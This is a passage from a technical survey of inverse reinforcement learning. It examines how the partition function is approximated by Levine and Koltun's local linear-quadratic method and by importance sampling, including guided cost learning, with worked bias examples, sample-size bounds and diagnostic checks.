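Doubling cannot reveal an error that both fits share, such as one caused by a wrong transition model. To check for that error, one has to refit the transition model on part of its data and see whether the estimated reward changes.

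## Replacing continuous dynamics with a local linear-quadratic model

As a robot arm gains links, its state soon has too many dimensions for a grid. An arm that moves in a plane has an angle and a velocity for each link, so two links already give a four-dimensional state. Levine and Koltun (2012) tried the grid-based 2008 method on such arms in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* and found it intractable beyond two links.

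Their own method uses the local linear-quadratic model instead of a grid. The model is reasonable close to a demonstration because a smooth reward is approximately quadratic there and smooth dynamics are approximately linear.

### A Gaussian integral in place of Z

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, the number of steps is fixed and λ = 1. The starting state and the actions then determine the whole trajectory. Stack all the actions into one vector u with d entries, and write r(u) for the total reward. The 2008 model gives

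log p(u) = r(u) − log ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ

where the integral is the partition function Z and runs over every possible action sequence ũ. Levine and Koltun replace r(ũ) inside the integral with its second-order expansion around the demonstration:

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀ(ũ−u) + ½(ũ−u)ᵀH(ũ−u)

Here g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. If H is negative definite, so that the reward curves downward in every direction, the integrand has the shape of a Gaussian. Completing the square gives

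log Z ≈ r(u) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g − ½log|−H| + (d/2)log 2π

Subtracting this from r(u) leaves Levine and Koltun's approximate log-likelihood:

log p(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½log|−H| − (d/2)log 2π

The first term is minus the height of the fitted peak above the demonstration, so it is never positive, and it is zero when the demonstration is on the peak. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. Without it, a reward of zero everywhere would fit best. Only the first term resembles least squares, although Belomestny and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, describe the method as a regularised least-squares fit. The formula was already in the 2012 paper, but there they credit the Laplace step to the guided cost learning paper of 2016.

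Actions affect the reward directly and through the states that follow, so the chain rule gives

g = r_u + J r_x

H = r_uu + J r_xx Jᵀ + (second derivatives of the states in the actions) · r_x

where subscripts mark derivatives of the reward and J contains the first derivatives of each state with respect to each earlier action. Evaluating the likelihood with the full H takes time cubic in the number of steps. Levine and Koltun drop the last term of H, which amounts to linearising the dynamics, and the time becomes linear in the number of steps. They then adjust the reward's parameters by gradient ascent and never have to solve a control problem.

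The formula is exact for any demonstration, however far from the optimum, when the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic with a negative definite H. It remains exact with additive Gaussian noise in the transitions, provided one computes the action distribution step by step from the soft Bellman equation.

### A quartic reward

Away from that case, the error can be large and can persist with unlimited data. Suppose the expert picks a single number u, the reward is −θ(u²/2 + u⁴/4), and the true θ is 1. Then g = −θ(u + u³) and H = −θ(1 + 3u²), and the approximate log-likelihood of one choice is, apart from terms without θ,

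½ log θ − (θ/2) (u + u³)² / (1 + 3u²)

Its maximum over a large dataset is at

θ̂ = 1 / average of (u + u³)² / (1 + 3u²)

Under the expert's true distribution that average is 0.499, so the estimate settles at 2.0, twice the true value. Numerical integration for other values of θ gives:

| True θ | Fitted θ with unlimited data | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 10 | 13.3 | 33% |
| 100 | 105.4 | 5.4% |
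| 1,000 | 1,006 | 0.6% |

For large θ the relative bias is about 6/θ, although this formula slightly overstates the bias at θ = 100. A larger θ keeps the expert's choices closer to zero, where the quartic term has little effect. The method is therefore most reliable when the demonstrations' distance from the optimum is small compared with the distance over which the curvature changes.

Two errors push the estimate upward. The quadratic expansion underestimates how bad the expert's worse choices are. At u = 1, it puts the peak reward 0.5θ above the demonstration's, but the true difference is 0.75θ. The formula also treats the choices as Gaussian, which would mean that doubling θ shrinks their spread by a factor of √2. The actual spread shrinks less because the quartic term already confines the choices.

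Statisticians often apply the Laplace approximation to a posterior distribution, which narrows as data accumulate, so the approximation error shrinks. Here it approximates the distribution of the expert's actions, which more demonstrations do not narrow. The resulting bias exceeds the standard error beyond about 700 demonstrations at θ = 100 and beyond about nine at θ = 1.

The bias can also distort the relative sizes of rewards. Suppose the expert also picks a second number v, independently, with reward −v²/2. The approximation is exact for v, so the fitted weight on v is correct, but the fitted weight on u is twice its true value. The fitted reward therefore penalizes mistakes in u, relative to mistakes in v, twice as much as the true reward does.

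### Curved dynamics, contacts and other routes

Linearising the dynamics adds an error that does not disappear near the optimum. For example, suppose one action u moves a hand to x = u + u²/2, with reward −(θ/2)((x−1)² + u²). The target is at 1, but the reward also penalises effort, so the best action is about 0.52 and the hand stops at 0.66. The curvature of the reward with respect to u is −2.97θ there, but linearising drops the second derivative of the dynamics and gives −3.31θ. The linearised likelihood therefore overestimates θ by about 12 per cent, however tightly the expert clusters around the best action. The error remains because the dropped term is multiplied by r_x, the derivative of the reward with respect to x, which is not zero here because the expert is trading distance against effort.

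Contacts are worse because they break the smoothness assumption. Just before a robot's foot touches the floor, the derivatives don't reflect the force the floor is about to exert. Levine and Koltun warn that discontinuous reward features are poorly suited to their method for the same reason.

Sometimes H is not negative definite, and the Gaussian integral diverges. This can happen when a driver straddles two lanes and the reward favours lane centres, because the driver is then near a local minimum of the reward. The problem is common early in the optimisation, when the candidate reward is still poor. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature with no gradient and a Hessian of minus the identity, and double its weight until −H is positive definite for every demonstration. They then reduce the weight to zero gradually, because reducing it too fast can make H nearly singular. If the final weight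 is above zero, the fitted likelihood belongs to a different reward. A positive determinant of −H does not guarantee that −H is positive definite, because two directions of upward curvature also make the determinant positive.

When several good routes exist, the local integral covers only the one that the expert took. Because r(u) cancels in the derivation, the local likelihood doesn't depend on the level of the reward. Suppose a driver takes the coast road nine times out of ten and the motorway otherwise. If there are equally many ways to drive each road, fitting the exact likelihood makes the coast road's reward higher by log 9, or about 2.2. The local likelihood has no term for this gap, so the gap can be inferred only indirectly, from how the driver steers along each road, and only if the same features matter on both.

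Levine and Koltun regard this as partly an advantage. A skilled driver may take every turn perfectly on a poor overall route, and a method that assumes global planning would wrongly infer that the driver prefers that route. They also acknowledge that when the demonstrations are globally optimal, their method ignores the information this optimality provides.

### Navigation, robot arms and driving

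The 2012 experiments included a navigation task on a plane, where the true reward had a peak in the centre and four pits around it. The learner received 25 Gaussian features on a grid and the squared size of the action. Each learned reward was scored by computing its best paths from 32 new starting states and measuring how much less true reward they gave than the truly best paths. Each test was repeated eight times.

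Both versions of their method, one with a linear reward and one with a Gaussian process, converged to the correct policy even when the demonstrations were only locally optimal. The linear version needed fewer demonstrations. The grid-based 2008 method did not converge to the correct policy from such demonstrations, however many it received. On the robot arm, extra links did not noticeably worsen the reward that the local method learned. The versions with and without linearised dynamics gave similar results.

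These results support using the method to find good paths, but they could not have revealed a bias in the reward's scale. Doubling a reward leaves its best paths unchanged, so the doubled θ in the quartic example would get a perfect score on this measure. The simulated experts also optimised, at least locally, so their demonstrations were near peaks of the reward, where a quadratic expansion works best.

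In the driving test, the Gaussian process version learned from sixteen 13-second human demonstrations of an aggressive driver, an evasive driver and a tailgater. Human demonstrations have no true reward to compare against, so Levine and Koltun compared the learned driving with held-out demonstrations. "Behind" and "in front" give the time spent within two car lengths of another car.

| Style | Speed, learned / human (km/h) | Behind, learned / human (s) | In front, learned / human (s) |
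|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 16.7 |
| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 2.8 |
| Tailgater | 97.5 / 115.3 | 111.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 7.0 |

The paper describes the statistics as similar, which is fair for the aggressive driver's speed. But the learned tailgater drove 15 per cent slower than the human and never spent time just in front of another car. The three styles are still easy to tell apart, but the table is weak evidence about the size of any reward weight.

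### Proofs for linear systems

Control theorists, who usually call the field inverse optimal control, have proved many results about estimation when the system really is linear-quadratic. They normally assume that the expert is exactly optimal and that the randomness comes from the system or the sensors instead of a softmax. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) proves that its estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true cost as noisy observations accumulate. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) extends consistency to systems with random disturbances as well as sensor noise, and to demonstrations of different lengths. Its estimator solves a convex problem, so a solver can reach the global optimum that the proof assumes.

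A popular method picks the cost that comes closest to satisfying the optimality conditions at the recorded points. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) cites a 2018 proof by Aswani, Shen and Siddiq that such methods are not consistent. For example, if an expert in one dimension applies u = −Kx and the sensor adds noise with a quarter of the variance of x, regressing the actions on the recorded states gives a gain of 0.8K, however much data there is. The inferred cost then penalizes state errors less than the expert's true cost does.

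In *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, Yu and Ni (2026) prove non-asymptotic bounds on the error for a given amount of noise, which consistency alone does not provide. They estimate the dynamics as well as the cost. For an expert with feedback gain K(t), the recorded states determine A − BK(t), where A describes how the system moves on its own and B describes how actions affect it. If K stays at 2, A = 1 with B = 1 cannot be distinguished from A = 0 with B = 0.5, because both give −1. If K falls to 1 near the end of the task, the two cases give 0 and −0.5, so they can be distinguished.

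The bounds depend on three numbers computable from the data: how varied the states are, how much the gain varies, and how clearly differences in cost show up in behaviour. The bounds worsen rapidly as any of these numbers approaches zero. The normalisation fixes the trace of the action-cost matrix, and the final-state cost must be a known multiple of the running state cost.

Some guarantees for these problems concern computation instead. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) gives a finite-time guarantee that the error is of order 1/k after k iterations. It leaves noisy or suboptimal demonstrations to future work.

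In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) represent the value function of a nonlinear system with polynomials instead of linearising the system. They solve a convex problem, assuming that the dynamics are known and the expert is exactly optimal. As the polynomial degree and the number of trajectories grow, the expert's behaviour becomes optimal under the estimated cost. The estimated cost converges to the true one, up to scale, if only one cost fits. They describe the effect of several earlier approximations, including grids, on accuracy as "theoretically unquantified".

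Their pendulum experiment shows an approximation error directly. The error in the cost weights fell sharply up to about 100 one-step demonstrations, then levelled off at around 5 per cent with lower-degree polynomials and 2 per cent with higher-degree ones. The pendulum's deterministic motion violated an assumption of the proof. However, *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) has since extended the theory to deterministic systems and to noisy observations whose noise distribution is known.

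*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) gives sample-size bounds outside the linear-quadratic case, for a method that solves a randomly sampled optimisation problem. But none of these results bounds the error of linearising a nonlinear system, because the linear-quadratic theorems assume a linear system and the nonlinear ones are about other approximations.

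### Linearising inside a filter

In studies of human movement, the researcher sees the arm but not the muscle commands, and the person sees the target imperfectly. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) built a likelihood for this situation in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*. They model the person as acting on a running estimate of the state, called the belief. States and beliefs together form a Markov process, though the recorded states alone do not. The method linearises the joint dynamics of states and beliefs around the recorded movement. One backward pass computes an approximately optimal control law, and one forward pass tracks a Gaussian distribution over the unseen belief and computes the likelihood of each new recorded state.

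The test of this method used 50 simulated trajectories for each of 100 parameter sets per task. The estimated parameters were two cost weights, a movement noise level and a perceptual noise level. The baseline was a maximum causal entropy method that also linearises but has no model of the person's uncertainty.

| Task | Median relative error, filter method | Median relative error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
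| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigation | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Cart and pole | 0.41 | 3.82 |

Since both methods linearise, the gap measures the value of modelling perception and gives little evidence about linearisation. In a further simulation, an agent could see its own position better near a light, so it walked to the light before heading for its target. The filter method correctly inferred that the agent's perception was poor, while the baseline wrongly inferred that the agent liked being in that part of the room.

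The remaining errors are substantial, with half the estimates on the cart and pole off by more than 41 per cent. The number of trajectories was fixed at 50, so it is unclear how much of this error would disappear with more data. The tests also favour the method, because the simulated agents planned with the same kind of linearisation that the estimator assumes. A person who plans better than that would introduce an error that these tests don't measure. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results when beliefs have several peaks, for instance when someone thinks a target is either on the left or on the right.

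A filter can also estimate the cost weights. *Extended Kalman Filtering for Recursive Online Discrete-Time Inverse Optimal Control* (2024) treats them as an unknown constant state and updates the estimate with each new measurement. The filter linearises the map from cost weights to optimal behaviour, although this map can be strongly nonlinear even in a linear system.

### Checking the local normaliser

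A natural first check, whether the demonstrations lie about as far from their fitted peaks as the model predicts, can miss a large error in θ. Under the Gaussian model, −gᵀH⁻¹g has mean d and variance 2d, but fitting the scale of the reward forces the mean to equal d. In the quartic example, θ is wrong by a factor of two, yet the variance is 2.16 instead of 2, so the check would almost certainly pass.

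A better check uses the fact that Z depends on the starting state and the reward but not on the demonstration, so local estimates of log Z from demonstrations that share a starting state should agree. In the quartic example at θ = 1, the estimate is 0.92 from a demonstration at u = 0 and −0.02 from one at u = 1, while the true value is 0.66. The check adds almost no computation because the fit has already computed g and H.

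The local normaliser is worth comparing with a sampled one on a few trajectories. One way to compute the sampled normaliser is to draw action sequences from a widened version of the fitted Gaussian and average exp(r) divided by each draw's density under that wider Gaussian. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) instead samples trajectories by Langevin dynamics, which takes noisy steps uphill in reward. Short trajectories work best because the averages get noisier as d grows. Some draws should start from other plausible routes, or both normalisers will miss those routes.

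The gap between the two values of log Z moves the maximum of the likelihood only if it changes with the reward, so the comparison has to cover several rewards, for example the fitted one at half, full and double scale. In the quartic example, increasing θ from 1 to 2 raises the local log-likelihood by 0.10 per demonstration and lowers the exact one by the same amount.

A final check is to count how often H needs correction. At the final reward, with the artificial curvature removed, a Cholesky factorisation of −H fails for every demonstration where the Gaussian integral does not exist. A few failures may point to recording errors or contacts. If failures are common, the demonstrations are not near peaks of the fitted reward, and the local likelihood does not suit them. Repeating the count with the full H, including the term that linearisation drops, is useful because a demonstration can pass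 with one version of H and fail with the other.

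## Estimating the partition function by sampling

A sampled estimate of Z needs no derivatives of the dynamics and can cover several routes at once, unlike the local linear-quadratic model. It needs M trajectories τ₁, …, τ_M that someone can run on the system or in a simulator, and the density q from which they came, called the proposal. With λ = 1, the estimate is

Ẑ = (1/M) Σⱼ vⱼ,  where vⱼ = exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

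For a linear reward R(τ) = θ·f(τ), the gradient of the log-likelihood becomes the demonstrated features minus the weighted sampled features:

(1/n) Σᵢ f(τᵢ) − Σⱼ vⱼ f(τⱼ) / Σⱼ vⱼ

The first sum runs over the n demonstrations and the others over the samples. Statisticians call the second term self-normalised because it divides by the sum of its own weights.

The analyst does not need to know the transition law. If the trajectory model multiplies in the transition probabilities, as the extended 2008 formula does, the same product appears in q and cancels, leaving exp(R(τ)) divided by the probability that the sampling policy assigned to the recorded actions. The cancellation does not fix the formula's weakness with random transitions, so the risky shortcut in Gleave and Toyer's example would still look attractive.

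### Random policies, noisy copies and trained controllers

The main sampling methods differ in where they get their trajectories. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) samples them from a policy fixed in advance, which picks actions uniformly at random in the paper's racetrack and gridworld tests. The method matches the demonstrated features to within a tolerance while keeping the learned trajectory distribution P as close as possible to Q, the distribution under a baseline policy. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q, which is the average of log(P/Q) under P, in nats. The solution gives each trajectory τ a probability proportional to Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)). The tolerance comes from Hoeffding's inequality and shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. It accounts for the error from having a limited number of demonstrations,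 but the method does not account for the error from having only M sampled trajectories.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this is the 2008 model if the baseline is uniform and all trajectories have the same length. For unequal lengths, it proposes leaving the baseline probability out of the weights, and warns that shorter trajectories would then get larger weights. But the formula gives larger weights to longer trajectories, at least before rewards are taken into account. With five equally likely actions, a ten-step trajectory gets 5⁸, or about 390,000, times the weight of a two-step one.

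Boularias and colleagues used ten demonstrations in each test. On a racetrack with 5,100 states, their method and a maximum entropy method with a learned transition model both recovered rewards close to the true one. On a 50 × 50 grid, the maximum entropy method never learned that the goal was valuable, while their method found a reward similar to the expert's from ten random trajectories.

Ten samples are unlikely to have given an accurate Z. A random walk of 100 steps visits at most about 100 of the 2,500 cells, so all ten walks will usually miss the goal. If the goal has its own feature, that feature's sampled count is then zero, and the gradient raises its weight at every step. Raising the weight is correct, but the samples don't limit how large it becomes. The test scored the optimal policy for the learned reward, and that policy would hardly change if the goal's weight were far too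 large.

Their third test was ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories, the reward it learned led to success every time. Ten of the reward's 290 features indicated whether the ball was in the cup, each for a different part of the movement. The policy search started from recorded human movements, perturbed just enough for the ball to miss.

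Path-integral IRL samples noisy copies of a demonstration. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (2011) assumes that the cost of a control is inversely proportional to its noise, which gives the optimal trajectories an exponential distribution. Aghasadeghi and Bretl simulated a point moving in a plane, with one demonstration, 50 noisy copies and six unknown cost weights. After each fit, they added the optimal trajectory under the current weight estimates. The estimates improved with each round, though they call the results preliminary.

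*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) applies path-integral IRL to robot arms and reports that it outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings. *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (2016) uses the same method to predict how people reach for objects in a shared workspace. It discards samples that collide with something, so its Z covers only collision-free movements.

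Early versions of path-integral IRL leave out the division by q. The sum then estimates the normaliser of q(τ) exp(R(τ)), so the fitted reward captures only how the expert's distribution differs from the proposal. For example, suppose the expert picks one number u with reward −θu²/2, so the choices have variance 1/θ, and the proposal is a zero-mean Gaussian with variance s². With unlimited data, the unweighted fit returns θ − 1/s². If s² is twice the expert's variance, the fitted θ is half its true value. If the two variances are equal, the fitted reward is zero, because the proposal already matches the expert's distribution.

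Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, observed the same kind of error. They took 40 demonstrations from known distributions of a simulated point mass and fitted a cost with and without the weights. Without the weights, the learned behaviour had about the right mean but far too much variance, as expected from a reward that is too weak.

Their own method trains the proposal along with the reward, an alternation closely related to adversarial training. Each round has three steps:

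1. Run the current controller a few times and add the trajectories to a pool.
2. Update the reward using the demonstrations and the whole pool.
3. Improve the controller for the new reward, with an entropy bonus and a limit on how far it may move.

The pool holds trajectories from many controllers, so the denominator of each trajectory's weight is its average density under all of those controllers. Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to the pool, and they fit a single Gaussian to them because the density that produced them is unknown.

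In simulated navigation, reaching and peg insertion, guided cost learning generally solved harder tasks than the two older methods. Giving those methods more samples usually didn't help, since the extra samples came from the same distribution. Finn and colleagues then taught a real robot two tasks from 25 to 30 human demonstrations each, using neural networks as the cost functions.

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, controller trained along with the reward | Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the finished reward |
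|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last column matters most to someone who wants a reward. On the pouring task, the finished reward produced a working controller much less often than joint training. Finn and colleagues explain that rewards learned for complex skills tend to fit the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward. The older method's failure on the robot is consistent with its success with the ball and cup, where it had hand-made features and a search that started close to a solution.

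### Bias in log Z and in the gradient

Ẑ is unbiased: averaged over repeated samples, it equals Z for any fixed reward, provided q covers every feasible trajectory. The likelihood needs log Z, however, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. Let w = v/Z, so that the weights have mean one, and write Ẑ/Z = 1 + x, where x has mean zero and variance Var(w)/M. Since log(1+x) ≈ x − x²/2,

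E[log Ẑ] − log Z ≈ −Var(w) / (2M)

Suppose the model picks one of two actions 80 per cent of the time at every step, while the proposal picks each with equal probability. The average of w² is 1.36 per step, so over ten steps Var(w) = 1.36¹⁰ − 1, or about 21. With 1,000 samples, log Ẑ is too low by about 0.01 on average and has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the noise matters more than the bias. Over 50 steps the formula gives a meaningless bias of −2,400, because Var(w)/M is no longer small, as the expansion assumes.

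The self-normalised gradient has a related bias. If μ is the model's true average of a feature, the weighted sample average misses it by about

−E[w² (f − μ)] / M

where the expectation is over the proposal. This is the derivative of the bias in log Z with respect to the feature's weight. The factor w² means that trajectories which the proposal draws too rarely dominate the error. If they are rich in some feature, the sampled average of the feature is too low, and the gradient pushes its reward too high. Maximising the sampled likelihood therefore tends to favour rewards under which the proposal is poor, since log Z is most underestimated there.

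The sampled likelihood can even have no maximum. If every demonstration reaches a goal and no sample does, raising the goal's reward raises the demonstrations' score and leaves Ẑ unchanged. The exact likelihood cannot grow without bound in this way, because Z also includes the trajectories that reach the goal. Finn and colleagues report that with small batches their objective frequently became unbounded until they added the demonstrations to the samples.

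That remedy puts the same trajectories in both terms of the gradient. If the demonstrations carry nearly all the weight, the two terms can almost cancel for a wide range of rewards, so a small gradient is weak evidence of a good fit. Drawing samples near the demonstrations causes a subtler problem, even with correct weights. If the demonstrations happen to miss a rare route, the proposal will probably miss it too. The sampling error in the demonstrations and the error in Z are therefore not independent, so one cannot simply add their variances.

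### Why the number of samples grows exponentially

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the target from the proposal. Here the target p is the trajectory distribution under the candidate reward. With M = exp(KL + t) samples, the average relative error of Ẑ is at most

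e^(−t/4) + 2 √P( log(p/q) > KL + t/2 )

where the probability is over trajectories drawn from the target. With M = exp(KL − t), Ẑ will most likely fall well short of Z once t exceeds the typical fluctuation of log(p/q). A second theorem gives essentially the same threshold for self-normalised averages, so the gradient is no easier to estimate.

Divergence adds up over a trajectory. A mismatch of 0.2 nats per step, about the divergence between an 80–20 choice and a coin toss, comes to 10 nats over 50 steps and 20 over 100. By the result, the sample size needed is about 22,000 trajectories for 50 steps and 485 million for 100. These figures are only orders of magnitude. In the coin-toss example, log(p/q) fluctuates by about 4 nats over 50 steps, so the figure of 22,000 could be too high or too low by a factor of 50.

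On the robot tasks, guided cost learning used between 75 and 130 sampled trajectories of 100 steps. By the same rule, 100 samples are enough for a total divergence of 4.6 nats, or 0.046 a step. Finn and colleagues' point-mass test suggests that the mismatch can be much larger. They report a divergence of 230.66 nats, summed over 100 steps, between the learned and true distributions, and describe the two as very close. If this were the divergence of the target from the proposal for whole trajectories, an accurate estimate of Z would take about 10¹⁰⁰ samples. The figure doesn't measure the error in Z, because it may be for the opposite direction and a sum over steps can differ from the divergence between whole trajectories. But it shows that a controller can match the demonstrations well by eye and still be far from adequate as a proposal.

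The direction of the divergence matters because guided cost learning minimises the opposite one. Its controller minimises expected cost minus entropy, which equals the divergence of the proposal from the target plus a constant. Suppose the target splits evenly between two routes and the controller takes the second only once in a million runs. This divergence is then just 0.69 nats, but 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss the second route, making Ẑ half of Z.

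The divergence of the target from the proposal is 6.2 nats here, so even the exp(KL) rule gives only 500 samples. The rule fails because log(p/q) is not concentrated, with a value of about −0.7 on one route and 13 on the other. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves a condition that covers such cases. Across a sequence of problems, Ẑ/Z converges to one if and only if p(τ)/q(τ), divided by M, converges to zero for a trajectory τ drawn from the target. Half of the target's trajectories here have a ratio of 500,000, so M must be much larger than that.

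Reusing samples after the reward has changed also increases the divergence. For a linear reward with F(θ) = log Z(θ), Chatterjee and Diaconis give the divergence between the new model and the one that produced the samples as

KL = F(θ₀) − F(θ) − (θ₀ − θ) F′(θ)

Suppose a task has 50 steps and two actions, one earning θ and the other −θ at each step. At θ = 0, the model chooses each action with equal probability. About 260 samples from this model are enough to estimate Z at θ = 0.5, but estimating Z at θ = 1 takes 13 million. With new samples drawn from the model at θ = 0.5, estimating Z at θ = 1 takes only about 30.

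This is the best argument for training the proposal as the reward changes. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests tempering, which moves from the proposal to the target in stages, instead of drawing more samples. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) argues for choosing the proposal by KL divergence (also called relative entropy).

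### A missed trajectory

The usual diagnostics can fail completely when the proposal misses something important. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 drawn from the proposal has weight e¹², or about 163,000, and all the others have weight 1. The average weight is

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × e¹² = 17.3

so the true log Z is 2.85. A sample of 1,000 trajectories misses the heavy one 90 per cent of the time. All the sampled weights are then 1, and the estimate of log Z is exactly 0. If the sample contains one heavy trajectory, the estimate jumps to 5.10. These rare overshoots are what make Ẑ unbiased, but a practitioner with a single sample will usually get 0. Bringing the standard error of Ẑ down to 10 per cent would take about 890,000 trajectories.

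The effective sample size is a common measure of how evenly the weights are spread:

ESS = (Σⱼ vⱼ)² / Σⱼ vⱼ²

The effective sample size equals M if all the weights are equal and 1 if one weight dominates. If a sample of 1,000 trajectories misses the heavy one, the effective sample size is 1,000 and the estimated variance of Ẑ is zero. Both are computed from the sampled weights, so neither can reflect a weight that is missing from the sample.

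Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this is a general defect of the estimated variance. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the target and the proposal. That sample size is astronomically large in their theorem, but they also give an ordinary example. The proposal is the distribution of 100 fair coin tosses, and the target is the same except that each coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small at sample sizes up to a million, which is misleading about the actual error.

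Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many repeated samples, and accepting M if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the missed-trajectory example, a single sample usually gives a share of 0.001, which passes, but the average over repetitions is about 0.095, which fails. Fifty repetitions would include the heavy trajectory at least once with 99 per cent probability, but they require 50,000 trajectories. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, with half of the target's probability on one point out of N, but they expect the diagnostic to work in many natural problems.

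In this example, the heavy trajectory has 94 per cent of the probability under the candidate reward. If the expert never takes that trajectory, the exact gradient would lower its reward sharply, but the sampled gradient omits it. A planner that later optimises the fitted reward may well find that trajectory.

### How M must grow with the number of demonstrations

Statisticians call this kind of fit Monte Carlo maximum likelihood when one set of samples is used for the whole likelihood. Econometricians call it simulated maximum likelihood and usually draw separate samples for each observation. The two approaches require different numbers of samples.

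Suppose all n demonstrations start in the same state and share one Ẑ, and the proposal happens to equal the model at the true reward. For a reward with one weight, whose feature has variance σ² over trajectories, the estimated weight has a variance of about

(1/σ²) (1/n + 1/M)

The standard error that ignores sampling noise in Ẑ includes only the 1/n term. The actual standard error is 41 per cent larger when M = n and 5 per cent larger when M = 10n. M has to grow faster than n for the noise to become negligible as data accumulate. If M stays fixed, the estimated reward never converges to the true one, however many demonstrations there are. A worse proposal distribution has roughly the same effect as a smaller M.

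If each demonstration has its own starting state and its own M samples, the noise in the n normalisers averages out, but the bias remains because each log Ẑ is too low on average by an amount of order 1/M. The bias is negligible only if it is small compared with the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n, so M has to grow faster than √n. With 10,000 demonstrations, that means well over 100 samples for each, or more than a million in total.

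These rates require a proposal chosen independently of the samples, weights whose variance is finite for all rewards near the true one, and an optimiser that finds the maximum. They also require a fixed horizon, because the required M can grow exponentially with the horizon.

Guided cost learning violates the first assumption. A fresh batch from the current controller gives an unbiased Ẑ for the reward that was set before the batch was drawn, but the method then fits the reward to those same samples, which favours rewards whose Ẑ happens to be too low. The old samples in the pool also influenced the later controllers, so the pool is not an independent draw from the average density that the weights use. Small batches add a bias at every update, and running more updates does not average it out.

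The rates might still hold if the controller converged to the model's trajectory distribution, because the weights would then be nearly constant. Finn and colleagues argue that their entropy bonus leads to this distribution at convergence, but their controllers are linear with Gaussian noise and can't represent two separate routes. Freezing the controller at the end, drawing a new independent set of trajectories and refitting the reward on that set alone can restore part of the theory. The proposal then doesn't depend on the new samples, although M still has to be large enough for the remaining divergence.

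### Measurements since 2025 and two further checks

Recent work continues to use sampled normalisers but gives little evidence about their accuracy. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and estimates Z by importance sampling. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) instead uses very few trajectories. Its Z is the sum of exp(R) over the demonstration and a small set of alternatives, each found by an optimal control solver for an earlier cost estimate. These trajectories are not sampled from a density, so there is no q to divide by.

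In Mehrdad and colleagues' point-mass tests, the set contains a single alternative, so the fit compares only the demonstration and the solver's latest attempt. The algorithm converged in 6, 2 and 2 iterations on three obstacle courses and gave trajectories closer to the true optimum than two path-integral methods did. They acknowledge that trajectories outside the set may be more probable than the demonstration, so they accept a new cost only if its optimal trajectory moves closer to the demonstration in features or in cost. On one course, a version without this check, regularisation or shortened copies of the trajectories failed completely to recover a good cost. The method is meant to find a useful cost with little computation, and its sum over two trajectories is not meant to be close to Z.

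*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a study of language-model training, comes closest to a direct comparison of sample sizes. It compares partition functions estimated from 4 and from 128 sampled responses and finds no clear advantage for the larger number. However, it compares the trained models' results, which could be similar even if the estimates of Z were quite different. For IRL, there appears to be no published measurement of the error in Ẑ or of its effect on the fitted reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, write that flexible machine-learning methods for estimating rewards lack formal guarantees for inference. Their own approach avoids Monte Carlo simulation.

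Such a measurement would be simple on a small problem, where the forward-backward computation gives Z exactly. On a large one, Beh and colleagues' condition suggests using the demonstrations. If the fitted model is right, held-out demonstrations are draws from the target, so one can compute exp(R(τ)) / (q(τ) Ẑ) for each of them and compare it with M. In the missed-trajectory example, an expert who behaves as the model predicts would follow the heavy trajectory 94 per cent of the time. The error would be immediately apparent, because most demonstrations would have a ratio of about 163,000 against an M of 1,000.

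Demonstrations cannot reveal a high-weight trajectory that the expert never takes. Optimising the fitted reward with a planner can help find one. If the weight of the trajectory the planner returns is comparable to the sum of all the sampled weights, Ẑ probably leaves out a large part of Z.

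## Fitting a density ratio with a classifier

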